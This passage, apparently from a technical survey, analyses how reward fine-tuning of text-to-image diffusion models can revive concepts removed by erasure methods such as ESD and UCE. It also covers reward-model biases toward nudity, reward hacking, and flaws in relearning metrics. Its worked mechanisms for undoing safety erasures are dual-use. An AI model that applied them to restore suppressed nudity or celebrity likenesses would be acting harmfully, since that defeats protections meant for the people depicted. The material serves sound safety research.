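Now let the reference be the erased model. Call the chance that it shows the erased concept for a given prompt the residual probability, $q$, and suppose that images with the concept score higher than the others by a reward edge $d$. Adding up the probabilities on each side gives the new chance $q^*$:

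$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{d/b}$$

With $d=0.5$ and $b=0.1$, the odds increase by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. The table gives $q^*$ for this edge.

| Residual probability after erasure | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.1$ | $b=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

Training can therefore undo an erasure that looks successful but leave a more thorough one intact. In Liu and Zhang's tests, a classifier still recognised erased objects in 0.5% of images after ESD and 11.2% after UCE. With an edge of 0.5 at $b=0.1$, training would raise these rates to 43% and 95%, if the classifier was right about those images.

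The edge of 0.5 is an assumption, but it is not large on the scale of ImageReward, the reward model used in the DPOK experiments. When Fan and colleagues trained on 104 everyday prompts, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55. For the prompt "Four roses", it rose from -0.52 to 1.12. Four Roses is also a whiskey brand, and before this training the model usually produced whiskey-related pictures for that prompt. Afterward it produced pictures of flowers. No concept had been erased from that model, but the example shows that a reward can change the subject of a prompt's pictures as well as how polished they look.

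The value of $b$ is harder to judge because the same value affects different models differently. Jena and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore by direct backpropagation with a KL penalty. The larger model, SDXL, made good pictures at a penalty weight of 10, but version 1.4 broke down at similar weights and did best at 0.1.

Repeated selection has a similar effect without any reinforcement-learning formula. One of the simpler methods that Black and colleagues tested generates images, discards the lowest-scoring 90% for each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the rest. If the erased concept appears in 1% of the images and always scores in the top tenth, it will appear in 10% of the selected images. If the fine-tuned model then produces the concept at exactly that rate, the concept could appear in every image selected in the next round.

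Amplification fails if the training run never generates an image of the concept. A run of 20,000 images would include about 200 examples at a residual probability of 1%, but at one in a million it would have only a 2% chance of including even one. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so a residual probability measured on "a painting by Van Gogh" is of little use for predicting the effect of training on prompts for cars. It describes the end point of ideal training, and a real run may stop well short of that. If the concept scores lower than the alternatives, the exponential makes it less likely. For example, an edge of -0.5 at $b=0.1$ reduces 1% to about 0.007%.

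### Small score gaps within a group

In the formula for amplification, a smaller reward edge has a smaller effect. Normalising scores within a group can remove that protection. Suppose that one image in a group of 24 shows the concept and scores higher than the rest by $\delta$, while the other 23 tie. The group's mean lies $\delta/24$ above the common score, and its standard deviation is $\delta\sqrt{23}/24$. The advantage of the image with the concept is then

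$$\hat A=\frac{23\delta/24}{\delta\sqrt{23}/24}=\sqrt{23}\approx 4.8$$

and each of the other images gets about -0.2. The gap $\delta$ has cancelled out. A preference too small for anyone to notice produces the same advantage as a strong one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe this effect for reward training in general and call it "illusory advantage". Reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images from one prompt. Training divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$, so when $\sigma_r$ is small, small gaps in score have a large effect on the gradient. Wang and colleagues blame this for images that became unnaturally dark under one reward model and oversaturated under another, while the scores kept rising. They did not test erased models, but a reward model's slight preference for an erased concept would be magnified in the same way.

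Normalisation also weakens the KL penalty. If the program divides the reward by $\sigma_r$ but leaves the penalty's weight $\beta$ unchanged, the balance between the two is the same as for raw scores with

$$b=\beta\sigma_r$$

For example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a spread of 0.04 within the group, a reward edge of 0.02 has the same effect in the amplification formula as an edge of 0.5 at $b=0.1$, and again raises the concept's frequency from 1% to 60%. This assumes that the spread stays constant, but in a real run it changes as the concept becomes more common.

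Real scores rarely tie, and ordinary variation shrinks the advantage. If the scores of the other images have a standard deviation equal to the gap $\delta$, the expected advantage of the concept is about 1 instead of 4.8. If their standard deviation is five times the gap, it falls to about 0.2, and the image with the concept will often score below the group's average. A concept with a residual probability of 1% also appears in only about 21% of groups of 24:

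$$1-0.99^{24}\approx 0.21$$

In the other 79%, normalisation does not directly help it. If the program adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, gaps much smaller than that constant also lose their effect.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues compare the images in a group pair by pair and use each image's share of wins as its reward. If the comparisons rank 24 images consistently, the best one gets an advantage of about 1.7, much less than 4.8. This makes training less sensitive to random errors in the scores. But an image that narrowly wins every comparison still gets the top reward, so a slight but consistent preference for an erased concept would remain a problem.

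### Weights shared between prompts

Suppose now that no training prompt names the concept and no image shows it. Training can still weaken the erasure, because the same weights serve every prompt. Let $L_E$ be the loss that the erasure minimised, such as ESD's squared distance from its deflected target. Let $g_E$ be its gradient and $g_R$ the gradient of the expected reward. A step of size $h$ that raises the reward changes the erasure loss by approximately

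$$L_E(\theta+h g_R)-L_E(\theta)\approx h\,g_E\cdot g_R$$

If the inner product is positive, a small step that improves the score also weakens the erasure. If it is negative, the same step strengthens the erasure. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step has no first-order effect on the erasure.

When the erasure has fully converged, $g_E$ is close to zero and this term disappears. What remains is the curvature term

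$$\tfrac{1}{2}h^2\,g_R^{T}H g_R$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_E$. At a minimum this term cannot be negative, so the reward step either leaves the erasure loss unchanged or raises it. The damage starts small but grows roughly with the square of the distance if training keeps pushing in the same direction. Ten times the distance means about a hundred times the damage, for as long as the approximation holds.

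UCE makes the interaction easy to see. Its edited matrix $W$ maps the erased concept's embedding $c$ to the stand-in's output $v^*$ instead of $W^{\text{old}}c$. Suppose that reward training uses another prompt with an embedding $c'$, and that changing the layer's output in the direction $a$ would raise the score. The gradient step adds $h\,a\,c'^{T}$ to $W$, so the output for the erased concept becomes

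$$v^*+h\,(c'\cdot c)\,a$$

If $c'$ and $c$ overlap and $a$ points partly from $v^*$ towards the old output, the step partly restores the concept. Training on a prompt for an oil painting could partly restore "Van Gogh" in this way if the reward favoured richer brushwork. Training on a prompt whose embedding is perpendicular to $c$ would not change this layer's output for $c$.

Classifier-free guidance is another way that training on some prompts can affect others, because it combines each prompt's prediction with one made without a prompt, which all prompts share. Black and colleagues trained this combination because training only the prediction made with a prompt soon ruined the pictures. If training shifts the shared prediction by $u$ and leaves the prediction for the erased name unchanged, the guided prediction for that name shifts by $(1-w)u$, where $w$ is the guidance weight. At their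 weight of 5, this shift is four times as large as $u$ and in the opposite direction. Whether it moves the prediction toward the erased concept depends on $u$.

There is good evidence that reward training affects prompts outside the training set, but not yet that it revives erased concepts. Black and colleagues trained a model for aesthetic quality on 45 animals, and it also scored higher on 38 other animals and, to a lesser extent, on 50 everyday objects. In another experiment, they rewarded images for matching prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original model never succeeded at that prompt, so training on it alone would probably have provided no useful signal, but training on the other prompts improved the model's results on it. Kodama and colleagues' experiments with small networks are more directly relevant to erasure, because supervised training on unrelated clauses often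 restored an erased one.

Such transfer may also leave the erasure intact, because the reward and the concept may use mostly different features, or because a LoRA may change parts of the network that matter little for the suppression. The erasure loss can also rise without the model relearning the concept, since the model's response to the erased name may move away from the deflected target and still produce something other than the concept.

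### The choice of reference model

In DPOK, training starts from the same pre-trained model that the KL penalty uses as its reference. After an erasure, "pre-trained model" could mean either the original or the erased model, and the two choices have opposite effects. If images with the concept earn the same reward as images without it, the optimal share of images showing the concept equals the reference model's share. With Liu and Zhang's average figures for objects erased by ESD, that share is about 75% if the reference is the original model and 0.5% if it is the erased model.

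The formula that Flow-GRPO uses for the penalty shows how the original would restore the concept:

$$\mathrm{KL}=k_t\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,c,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the predicted velocity, and $k_t$ is a positive factor that depends on the noise level and the length of the step but not on the models' predictions. When the prompt names the erased concept, the erased and original models predict different velocities because of the erasure. Reducing the penalty reduces this difference. Unlike amplification, this works even if no sample shows the concept, because the program compares predictions on images that are still noisy.

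A low score for images that show the concept could counteract the effect. With the original as reference and $b=0.1$, these images would have to score about 0.64 lower than the others to keep the concept at 0.5%. A smaller $b$ weakens the pull towards the original, but it also lets the reward amplify the concept more.

If a developer freezes a copy of the weights at the start of reward training, the reference model is the erased model. The reference could instead be the original, unerased model if a configuration file names the public version of the generator, or if the erasure exists only as a LoRA and the program computes the reference by switching off all LoRA matrices. In Diffusion-DPO, the reference affects training only through the training pairs, so using the original model does the most harm when some pairs show the erased concept.

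With the erased model as reference, any departure from its predictions lowers the reward, so the KL penalty resists relearning. It does not stop amplification, since the calculation that raised 1% to 60% already used the erased model as reference. As Liu and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, their analysis of lost variety, the penalty also acts only on images that the current model generates during training. If a developer removes the concept's name from the training prompts, the penalty is never computed for prompts that name it, where erasure matters most. Changes to shared weights can then alter the model's response to those prompts without directly incurring a penalty. For the same reason, removing the name limits the harm from using the original model as reference.

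### When reward training strengthens the erasure

In the derivations for amplification, group normalisation and shared weights, the direction of the effect depends on whether images with the erased concept score higher or lower than the alternatives. If they score lower, amplification makes them rarer, and a single such image in a group of 24 gets an advantage of -4.8 when the other 23 score equally. With a quality score, this would happen by luck, depending on which images the reward model scores higher. A developer can also deliberately make images with the concept score lower.

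*FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses Flow-GRPO itself as an erasure method on FLUX.1 Schnell, a flow model. For nudity, the reward combines a nudity detector's output with a measure of how well the image matches a version of the prompt without nudity. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for ESD. In *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) likewise train Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a detector-based reward, equal to one minus the probability of unsafe content that the detector assigns to each image.

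These experiments use reward training to erase concepts, and do not test whether a later quality reward undoes a separate erasure. But for objects and styles, *FlowErase-RL* reports a variant that also rewarded images for matching the prompt that named the concept. This severely weakened the erasure and did little to preserve the model's other abilities.

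## Why quality scores can favour erased content

Reward training amplifies an erased concept only if images of the concept earn a higher reward than what the erased model would otherwise draw. This can happen because the reward model scores the concept itself highly, or because erasure damaged the pictures and undoing it improves them.

### What the common reward models measure

The LAION aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt. It is a small network that takes as input an image embedding from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Schuhmann trained it to predict the 1-to-10 ratings people give when asked how much they like an image (*LAION-Aesthetics*, 2022). Black and colleagues used a version of it as their aesthetic reward.

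Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where those ratings came from. About 60% of the images were photographs from an English-language competition website, with about 210 votes each. Most of the rest were AI-generated and usually had a single rating. Fifty enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated images. Schuhmann chose the network and the mix of data partly based on which results he liked best.

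The other common reward models take the prompt as well as the image as input, and were trained on human choices between images generated from the same prompt. ImageReward's annotators rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking it, and *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that this produced 137,000 expert comparisons. PickScore's data came from users of a web app, who wrote their own prompts, some of them unsafe, and picked the better of two images. HPSv2's annotators compared images from many generators, according to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). Their instructions put image quality ahead of fit to the prompt.

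Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, replaced CLIP with a larger vision-language model and added photographs to the data. They kept only the photographs in the top 10% of each category by aesthetic-predictor score, so the older predictor helped decide what counted as a good photograph for the newer one. They also tested how often each reward model agrees with people about which of two images is better:

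| Reward model | Built on | Human judgements used in training | Agreement on HPSv3's test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | CLIP | ratings of 428,632 images | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons | 58.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 comparisons | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 comparisons | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million comparisons | 76.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%. HPSv3 has an advantage here because the test pairs come from its own dataset. On ImageReward's test pairs, HPSv3 scored 66.8%, barely ahead of ImageReward's 65.1%.

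Preference models usually turn two scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ into the probability that a person prefers the first image:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

On this scale, an edge of 0.5 means people would choose the image with the concept 62% of the time. In the earlier amplification example, an edge of that size raised a concept from 1% of images to 60%, so a preference that more than a third of people don't share could restore an erased concept. Reward models that rescale their scores need a different conversion from edge to percentage.

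### Nudity and the gradient of a reward model

The most detailed evidence that reward models favour a commonly erased concept concerns nudity. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) took generators with nothing erased and searched for input noise that would raise each picture's score. Their prompts, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations. Some prompts left out the group, the situation or both.

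The experiment used three generators that turn noise into an image in a single step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The program drew an image from noise $\epsilon$ and the prompt $p$, scored it with a reward model $R$ and changed the noise in the direction that raised the score:

$$\epsilon_{t+1}=\epsilon_t+\eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon_t}\big[K(\epsilon_t)+\gamma R(G_\theta(\epsilon_t,p),p)\big]$$

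Here $G_\theta$ is the frozen generator, $\eta$ the step size, $K$ a term that regularises the noise and $\gamma$ the weight of the reward. After 100 such steps, Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the final picture with the first one in two ways. A classifier sorted each image into four levels of unsafe content, and any level above "neutral" counted as unsafe. A segmentation program measured skin exposure as

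$$\text{skin exposure}=\frac{\text{body skin}}{\text{body skin}+\text{face}+\text{clothes}+\text{hair}}$$

where each term is an area in the picture. This second measure can detect a change, such as a shorter skirt, that doesn't alter the classifier's verdict.

PickScore increased both the share of unsafe images and skin exposure the most. On average, it raised the unsafe share by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and the increase in skin exposure was 2.3 times as large for women. Its largest effect was on PixArt-α, where the unsafe share rose by 25 points. In some examples, people lost clothes and took up sexualised poses during the search, although none of this was in the prompts. ImageReward and the LAION predictor produced a similar gap between women and men in unsafe images on SD-Turbo.

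The ranking of the reward models is less certain than PickScore's own result. Each reward had a preset weight, such as 0.05 for PickScore, 1.0 for ImageReward and 5.0 for HPSv2, and different weights might have changed the order. The experiment also included a baseline that depended only on fine detail in the image, to show what optimisation does without a learned reward. But the paper's main text describes this baseline as rewarding fine detail, while the appendix describes it as penalising fine detail, which makes it hard to use for comparison.

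Optimising for a reward can change who appears in a picture as well as how the picture looks. In a separate test, Abdel Magid and colleagues started from noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". Of the people who had not originally appeared White, a classifier labelled 89.2% as White after optimisation with HPSv2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women became men. HPSv2 and ImageReward also scored White people highest in matched sets of existing pictures, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest".

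The search in these experiments finds new noise for one picture at a time and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. But it uses the same reward gradient that methods such as DRaFT use to update the weights, and the results show that in an ordinary generator this gradient can lead from a clothed figure to an undressed one. This might not happen in an erased model.

Evidence from training is weaker but shows the same pattern. Jena and colleagues observed more unsafe images after fine-tuning on PickScore than on HPSv2, even for harmless prompts, but gave no figures. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) measured the effect of training Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the human votes used to train PickScore. For prompts from that dataset, an automatic checker flagged 4.4% of images as unsafe before training, 5.8% after Diffusion-DPO and 5.4% after Diffusion-KTO, which learns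 from images marked individually as liked or disliked. For HPSv2's safer prompts, the share rose from 1.0% to 1.3% with both methods. These rises are much smaller than those in the noise search. Both methods also train on the preferred images, so the models may have copied some of the unsafe content. None of these models had undergone erasure.

### Faces and artistic styles

Celebrities are another common target of erasure, and reward models may favour their faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that models trained on human preferences give higher scores to more attractive faces, whatever the caption. ImageReward shows the effect less, perhaps because its instructions to annotators put the least weight on personal taste. The paper attributes the pattern to preference training because many of the affected models started from CLIP, which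 served as a control. The comparison used edited pictures, and some edits may have come out better than others.

If erasing an actor makes the generator draw an average-looking stranger, such a reward model could score the actor's own face higher. If the stranger is better-looking than the actor, it could favour the stranger instead. The study did not test any models with erased concepts.

For artistic styles, Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. They list the highest and lowest scores:

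| Category | High median scores | Low median scores |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Impressionism 5.89, Realism 5.87 | Cubism 5.50, Pop Art 5.05, Abstract Expressionism 4.96 |
| Subject | Cityscape 5.97, Portrait 5.90 | Nude 5.45, Abstract 4.94 |
| Artist | Édouard Cortès 7.09, Antoine Blanchard 6.94 | Pablo Picasso 5.51, Andy Warhol 5.22, Salvador Dalí 5.17 |

The edge depends on what the erased model draws instead. If a developer erases Cortès, who painted city streets, and the model then draws ordinary cityscapes, the edge is 1.12, based on median scores. With a KL weight of 0.1, ideal reward training would multiply the odds of his style by about 73,000. If a developer erases Picasso and the model draws ordinary portraits, the edge is -0.39, and the same training would make Picasso's style about 50 times less likely. Edges in an actual model would differ, because these scores come from real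 paintings, in which style is mixed up with subject. Impressionists, for example, painted many landscapes, which score highly regardless of style.

### Concepts that score low or make no difference

The low score for nude paintings suggests that the LAION predictor would work against restoring nudity, at least in paintings. But in a large web collection, images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to score above 6.5, while images whose captions mentioned men were less likely to. The predictor's effect on nudity therefore probably depends on the kind of picture.

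Violence and horror may also score low. In the photography competitions that supplied most of the predictor's training data, entries on negative themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings. Voters judged each photograph against its competition's theme, but the predictor learned to predict only the average rating, so it may score a good picture of something frightening as mediocre. *Position* (2025), a paper about the narrowing effect of a single standard of beauty, found a similar tendency in HPSv3, which gave deliberately ugly or flawed professional photographs much lower scores than clean images, even when the prompt specified the flaws. If a developer erased a style of this kind, training on HPSv3 would probably help keep it erased.

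For most objects, there is little reason to expect quality scores to strongly favour the erased concept. The LAION predictor doesn't use the prompt, so it will favour pictures of a tench only if they happen to look better than their replacements. Reward models that do use the prompt can favour the concept when the prompt names it, because an image that shows the concept can score higher for accuracy even if it looks no better than what the erased model draws. That would explain why the prompt-matching reward in *FlowErase-RL* weakened the erasure. Removing the concept's name from the training prompts removes this direct incentive.

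### Repairing the damage from erasure

Even a reward model with no preference for the concept could favour its return if erasure made the pictures worse. In *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an aesthetic predictor to compare erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They observed that weak erasures can keep high scores because their pictures still look like the original model's. Their own method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed direction, with adjustable strength, to the model's internal activations during generation.

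As this strength increased on Stable Diffusion 3.5, styles disappeared more completely, while the aesthetic score fell, levelled off, then fell again. For celebrities, the score fell slightly and then stayed level. This is the clearest comparison because only the strength changes. The differences between methods on FLUX.1 are less regular. In the table, lower values for style similarity and nudity mean more complete erasure, and CA stands for Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method.

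| FLUX.1 version | Style similarity to original | Aesthetic score, style prompts | Nudity detector | Aesthetic score, nudity prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 6.832 | 0.359 | 6.315 |
| CA | 0.362 | 6.940 | 0.044 | 6.373 |
| ESD | 0.220 | 6.357 | 0.239 | 6.606 |
| UCE | 0.209 | 6.587 | 0.167 | 6.124 |
| Steering | 0.192 | 6.662 | 0.023 | 6.631 |

CA was the least effective at removing styles and had the highest score, as Li and colleagues' explanation predicts. But steering was the most effective and still scored higher than ESD and UCE. For nudity, every erased version except UCE scored higher than the original model, so a reward based on this predictor would not generally favour undoing the erasure.

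Li and colleagues also warn that a lower aesthetic score does not necessarily mean a worse picture. Their method sometimes replaced a painter's style with one that was rare in the predictor's training data, such as pixel art or ink wash, and the predictor may give such styles low scores however well the model draws them. Reward training pushes the model towards higher scores even when they don't reflect quality, so it could still undo the erasure. The distinction does matter to a developer deciding whether the model needs repair, because its pictures may be no worse than before.

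A lower score after erasure also doesn't show that reward training will undo the erasure. If the original model scores higher, the score must rise overall along the straight line from the erased weights to the original ones, but it may not rise at first. Another change, such as stronger contrast, may also raise the score faster.

When erasure has damaged a neighbouring concept, UCE's formula shows how repairing that damage can restore the erased one. Take the simplest edit, with no preservation penalty, and let the erased concept's embedding $c$ and a neighbour's embedding $c'$ both have length 1. Write $\rho=c\cdot c'$ for their similarity. Replacing $W^{\text{old}}c$ with the stand-in's output $v^*$ also shifts the neighbour's output by

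$$\rho\,(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c)$$

The smallest change to the matrix that cancels this shift adds $\rho\,(W^{\text{old}}c-v^*)\,c'^{T}$. Applied to the erased concept, the same change gives

$$\rho^2\,(W^{\text{old}}c-v^*)$$

This points straight from the stand-in to the old output. Because the similarity $\rho$ is squared, the repair moves the erased concept back whether $\rho$ is positive or negative. Repairing a neighbour with a similarity of 0.5 moves the concept 25% of the way back, compared with 81% for a similarity of 0.9 and 1% for 0.1.

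This could happen in cases like the one Amara and colleagues measured, where erasing cats also spoiled pictures of similar animals. Either supervised fine-tuning or reward training could cause it, since both can repair the neighbour. The calculation assumes that training returns the neighbour's output to its old value in this one layer, but a real reward may favour a different output, and training may make the repair elsewhere in the network.

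The two causes of a positive edge would need different remedies. If the reward model favours the concept itself, a developer could change the reward model. If undoing the erasure repairs damage that the erasure caused, a developer could use a less damaging erasure method, so that reversing it would improve quality less.

### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score but makes the images worse by the standard the score was supposed to measure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds an image from a sequence of tokens, on several rewards in turn. When the reward was a version of HPS, preference and aesthetic scores rose, but the images did worse on measures of whether the right objects appeared. The pictures became oversaturated, and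 some showed duplicated limbs or distorted objects. After about 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse as well.

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models penalise such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images, one with visible defects and one without, and checked the labels by human judgement. ImageReward scored the clean image higher in 133 pairs, HPS in 108 and the aesthetic predictor in only 84. Training on the aesthetic predictor could therefore make some defects more common.

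Higher scores can also reflect real improvement in some respects. On the WISE benchmark, the same HPS training raised Janus-Pro's realism from 0.355 to 0.452. In the human evaluation in *ImageReward* (2023), people preferred images from fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 to images from the original in 58.4% of comparisons when ImageReward supplied the reward, 56.9% with PickScore and 52.9% with HPS. But *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows that Diffusion-DPO drifts towards oversaturated or distorted images as training continues.

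An erased concept can return without any reward hacking. If people like a painter's style and the reward model predicts this correctly, bringing the style back raises the score, and people voting on image quality would also rate the model as improved. Reward hacking can also occur without undoing the erasure, for example when a model raises its score only by making colours brighter.

Reward hacking and relearning an erased concept can coincide. When following PickScore's gradient undresses a person in a picture meant to show someone eating a pizza, the score rises, but whoever wrote the prompt would probably consider the picture worse. If nudity had been erased from that generator, the same change would be both reward hacking and relearning.

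## How relearning is measured

Quality scores can rise whether or not an erased concept has returned, so relearning needs its own measurement. The basic quantity is the concept rate, the share of images in which a detector finds the concept for a fixed list of prompts. A researcher needs this rate for the original model ($q_O$), the erased model ($q_E$) and the erased model after further training ($q_T$), using the same prompts and detector each time. The fraction of the erasure that training has undone is then

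$$F=\frac{q_T-q_E}{q_O-q_E}$$

At 0 the erasure has held, and at 1 the concept is as common as it was before erasure.

Many papers instead report an erasure rate, the share of images in which the detector does not find the concept. This rate means little without the original model's rate for comparison. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports that the detector found no nudity in 52.5% of images from the original Stable Diffusion 3 and in 49.5% after erasure with UCE, so UCE did not reduce detected nudity.

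A baseline is needed even when prompts are chosen because they reliably produce the concept. The same paper kept only prompts for which Stable Diffusion v1.4 had shown the concept in all five test images. In the evaluation, the detector still found no tench in 32% of that model's images and no nudity in 25%. Some prompts had probably passed by luck, since a prompt that works 80% of the time has a one-in-three chance of passing.

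A measured concept rate of zero also has a margin of error. If a detector finds nothing in 200 images, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With the reward edge of 0.5 and KL weight of 0.1 from the earlier amplification example, ideal reward training would raise a rate of 1.5% to 69%. An erased model can therefore pass a 200-image test and still produce the concept often enough for training to amplify it.

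### Detectors and their errors

NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, looks for exposed body parts and gives each a confidence score. The result depends on which parts are counted as nudity. *Robust Concept Erasure* counts an image as nudity if any of nine parts, including feet, bellies and armpits, scores above 0.45. Under this rule, an image of a clothed person with bare feet would count as nudity, and reward training that produced more summer clothing would look like relearning.

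*VisualErase* reports that NudeNet often flags censored or harmless pictures, and replaces it with an evaluator built on LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that judges whether images are safe. This evaluator counts only recognisable explicit nudity, which it found in 35.6% of the original model's images and 2.5% of ESD's. The nine-part rule gave 75% and 31.5%, but the two papers used different prompts, so the detectors explain only part of the gap.

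The stricter rule can miss a partial return of the erased concept. After erasure, the model in *VisualErase* sometimes drew a blur or a censor-like texture over part of the body, and the evaluator counts such images as clean. Later training for sharper pictures might remove the blur. Alam and colleagues also warn that both NudeNet and LlavaGuard can misjudge artistic nudes and medical images, and that their classifications reflect cultural biases in their training data.

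Q16, an older classifier, detects inappropriate images in general, so its score could rise because of violence even when the erased concept was nudity. Alam and colleagues replaced it with LlavaGuard, citing an earlier finding that Q16 was unreliable.

For painters' styles, the result depends on how high the style must rank among a classifier's guesses. *VisualErase* counts an image as a success only if the classifier ranks Van Gogh first among 129 possible answers, and the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 succeeds in 76% of images. *Robust Concept Erasure* takes its classifier from the same earlier work but accepts Van Gogh anywhere in the top ten. The original model then succeeds every time, though on prompts screened for success. The looser rule can detect a faint return of the style, but random guessing would also put Van Gogh in the top ten in about 8% of images. After erasure with AdvUnlearn,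 the classifier put him there in 8% of images, which may mean that none of the style was left.

Face recognition has similar problems. *VisualErase* tested whether three prompt-based attacks could make a model generate Taylor Swift again after erasure, and a celebrity detector counted eight pictures as her. The researchers looked at all eight and recognised her in none. The eight exclude the detector's hits from a separate attack that used no text and had a 6% success rate.

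CLIP similarity can also be used to detect a concept, by comparing an image with a phrase such as "a painting by Van Gogh". It works for any concept that has a name, but it has no natural cut-off between present and absent. A picture of a village under a starry sky may match the phrase fairly well without any of Van Gogh's brushwork. CLIP is also a poor way to evaluate training that used a CLIP-based reward model such as PickScore, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

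Even a fairly accurate detector can badly mismeasure a rare concept. If a detector flags a share $s$ of the images that show the concept and a share $f$ of those that don't, the measured rate is

$$q_{\text{measured}}=s\,q+f\,(1-q)$$

Suppose $s=0.87$ and $f=0.13$, so the detector correctly classifies 87% of images that show the concept and 87% of those that don't. If the erased model shows the concept in 1% of its images, the detector will flag 13.7% of them, and about 94% of the flagged images will be false alarms.

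Comparing two models helps because constant false alarms cancel. If the true rate rises from 1% to 11%, the measured rate rises from 13.7% to 21.1%, which correctly shows an increase but puts it at 7.4 points instead of 10. But reward training can also change the detector's sensitivity $s$ and false alarm rate $f$, by making objects crisper or by showing more bare skin. People should therefore label a sample of images from every model, including images the detector did not flag, without knowing which model made them.

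### CLIP score and FID

Two further measures track whether the generator still works. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image $I$ and its prompt $T$:

$$\text{CLIP score}=\frac{f_I(I)\cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

Papers often multiply the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, by 100, but the useful range is much narrower than 0 to 100. In *Robust Concept Erasure*, the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 scored 25.75 on ordinary captions. SAeUron, an erasure method based on sparse autoencoders, averaged 14.07 across six erased concepts. Its erasure rate was 100%, but after it erased Van Gogh's style, five everyday objects such as apples and dogs had also vanished from every image. If quality training repaired a generator in that state, the erased concept might return along with everything else.

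FID passes generated and real images through an image-recognition network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscript $r$ stands for real images and $g$ for generated images. FID doesn't take the prompts into account, so it can improve even when the images match them less well. In *VisualErase*, erasing Van Gogh with MACE improved FID from 14.0 to 12.4 but lowered the CLIP score from 26.6 to 23.5. FID also improves when images look more like its reference collection, which is usually everyday photographs. Aesthetic training that shifts a model's output from photographs to paintings could therefore worsen FID even if people liked the results.

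Neither measure can show relearning when researchers compute it on ordinary captions, because these rarely involve the erased concept. A model can fully regain Van Gogh's style without visibly changing its average score over 30,000 images of everyday subjects such as kitchens and buses.

### Drift, robustness and the SPQR score

SPQR combines safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness into one number, which Alam and colleagues use to rank eleven safety methods after harmless supervised fine-tuning. Its central quantity is the safety drift,

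$$\Delta_h=h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}}$$

where $h$ is the rate of harmful images on a set of harmful prompts. The benchmark then converts drift into a robustness score:

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

$R$ is 0.5 when there is no drift, and it exceeds 0.5 only if the model becomes safer during fine-tuning. The effect of a positive drift depends on the units of $h$. If harm rises by five percentage points, $R$ is 0.007 when $h$ is in per cent, which indicates near-total failure and is hardly distinguishable from the score for a fifty-point rise. When $h$ is a fraction, the same rise gives an $R$ of 0.49, almost the same as no drift.

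Alam and colleagues define safety as $1-h/100$, so $h$ must be a percentage. Their published scores don't fit that reading. The erasure method SalUn has a safety of 0.998, so 0.2% of its images were harmful before fine-tuning. Its drift therefore can't fall below -0.2, and $R$ can't exceed about 0.55, yet they report robustness scores as high as 1.000 for SalUn. Treating $h$ as a fraction doesn't work either, because $R$ would then have to lie between 0.27 and 0.73, and some published scores are close to 0.01. They describe all four scores as normalised to between 0 and 1, so the printed formula may omit a rescaling step. Until someone clarifies this, readers can't safely convert a published robustness score back into a change in the harm rate.

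The final SPQR score is a harmonic mean:

$$\text{SPQR}=\frac{4}{1/S+1/P+1/Q+1/R}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any component is low, so a safe but useless model can't score well. If the other components are perfect, the formula as printed gives 0.8 for a model with no drift and 0.03 for one that has drifted five points.

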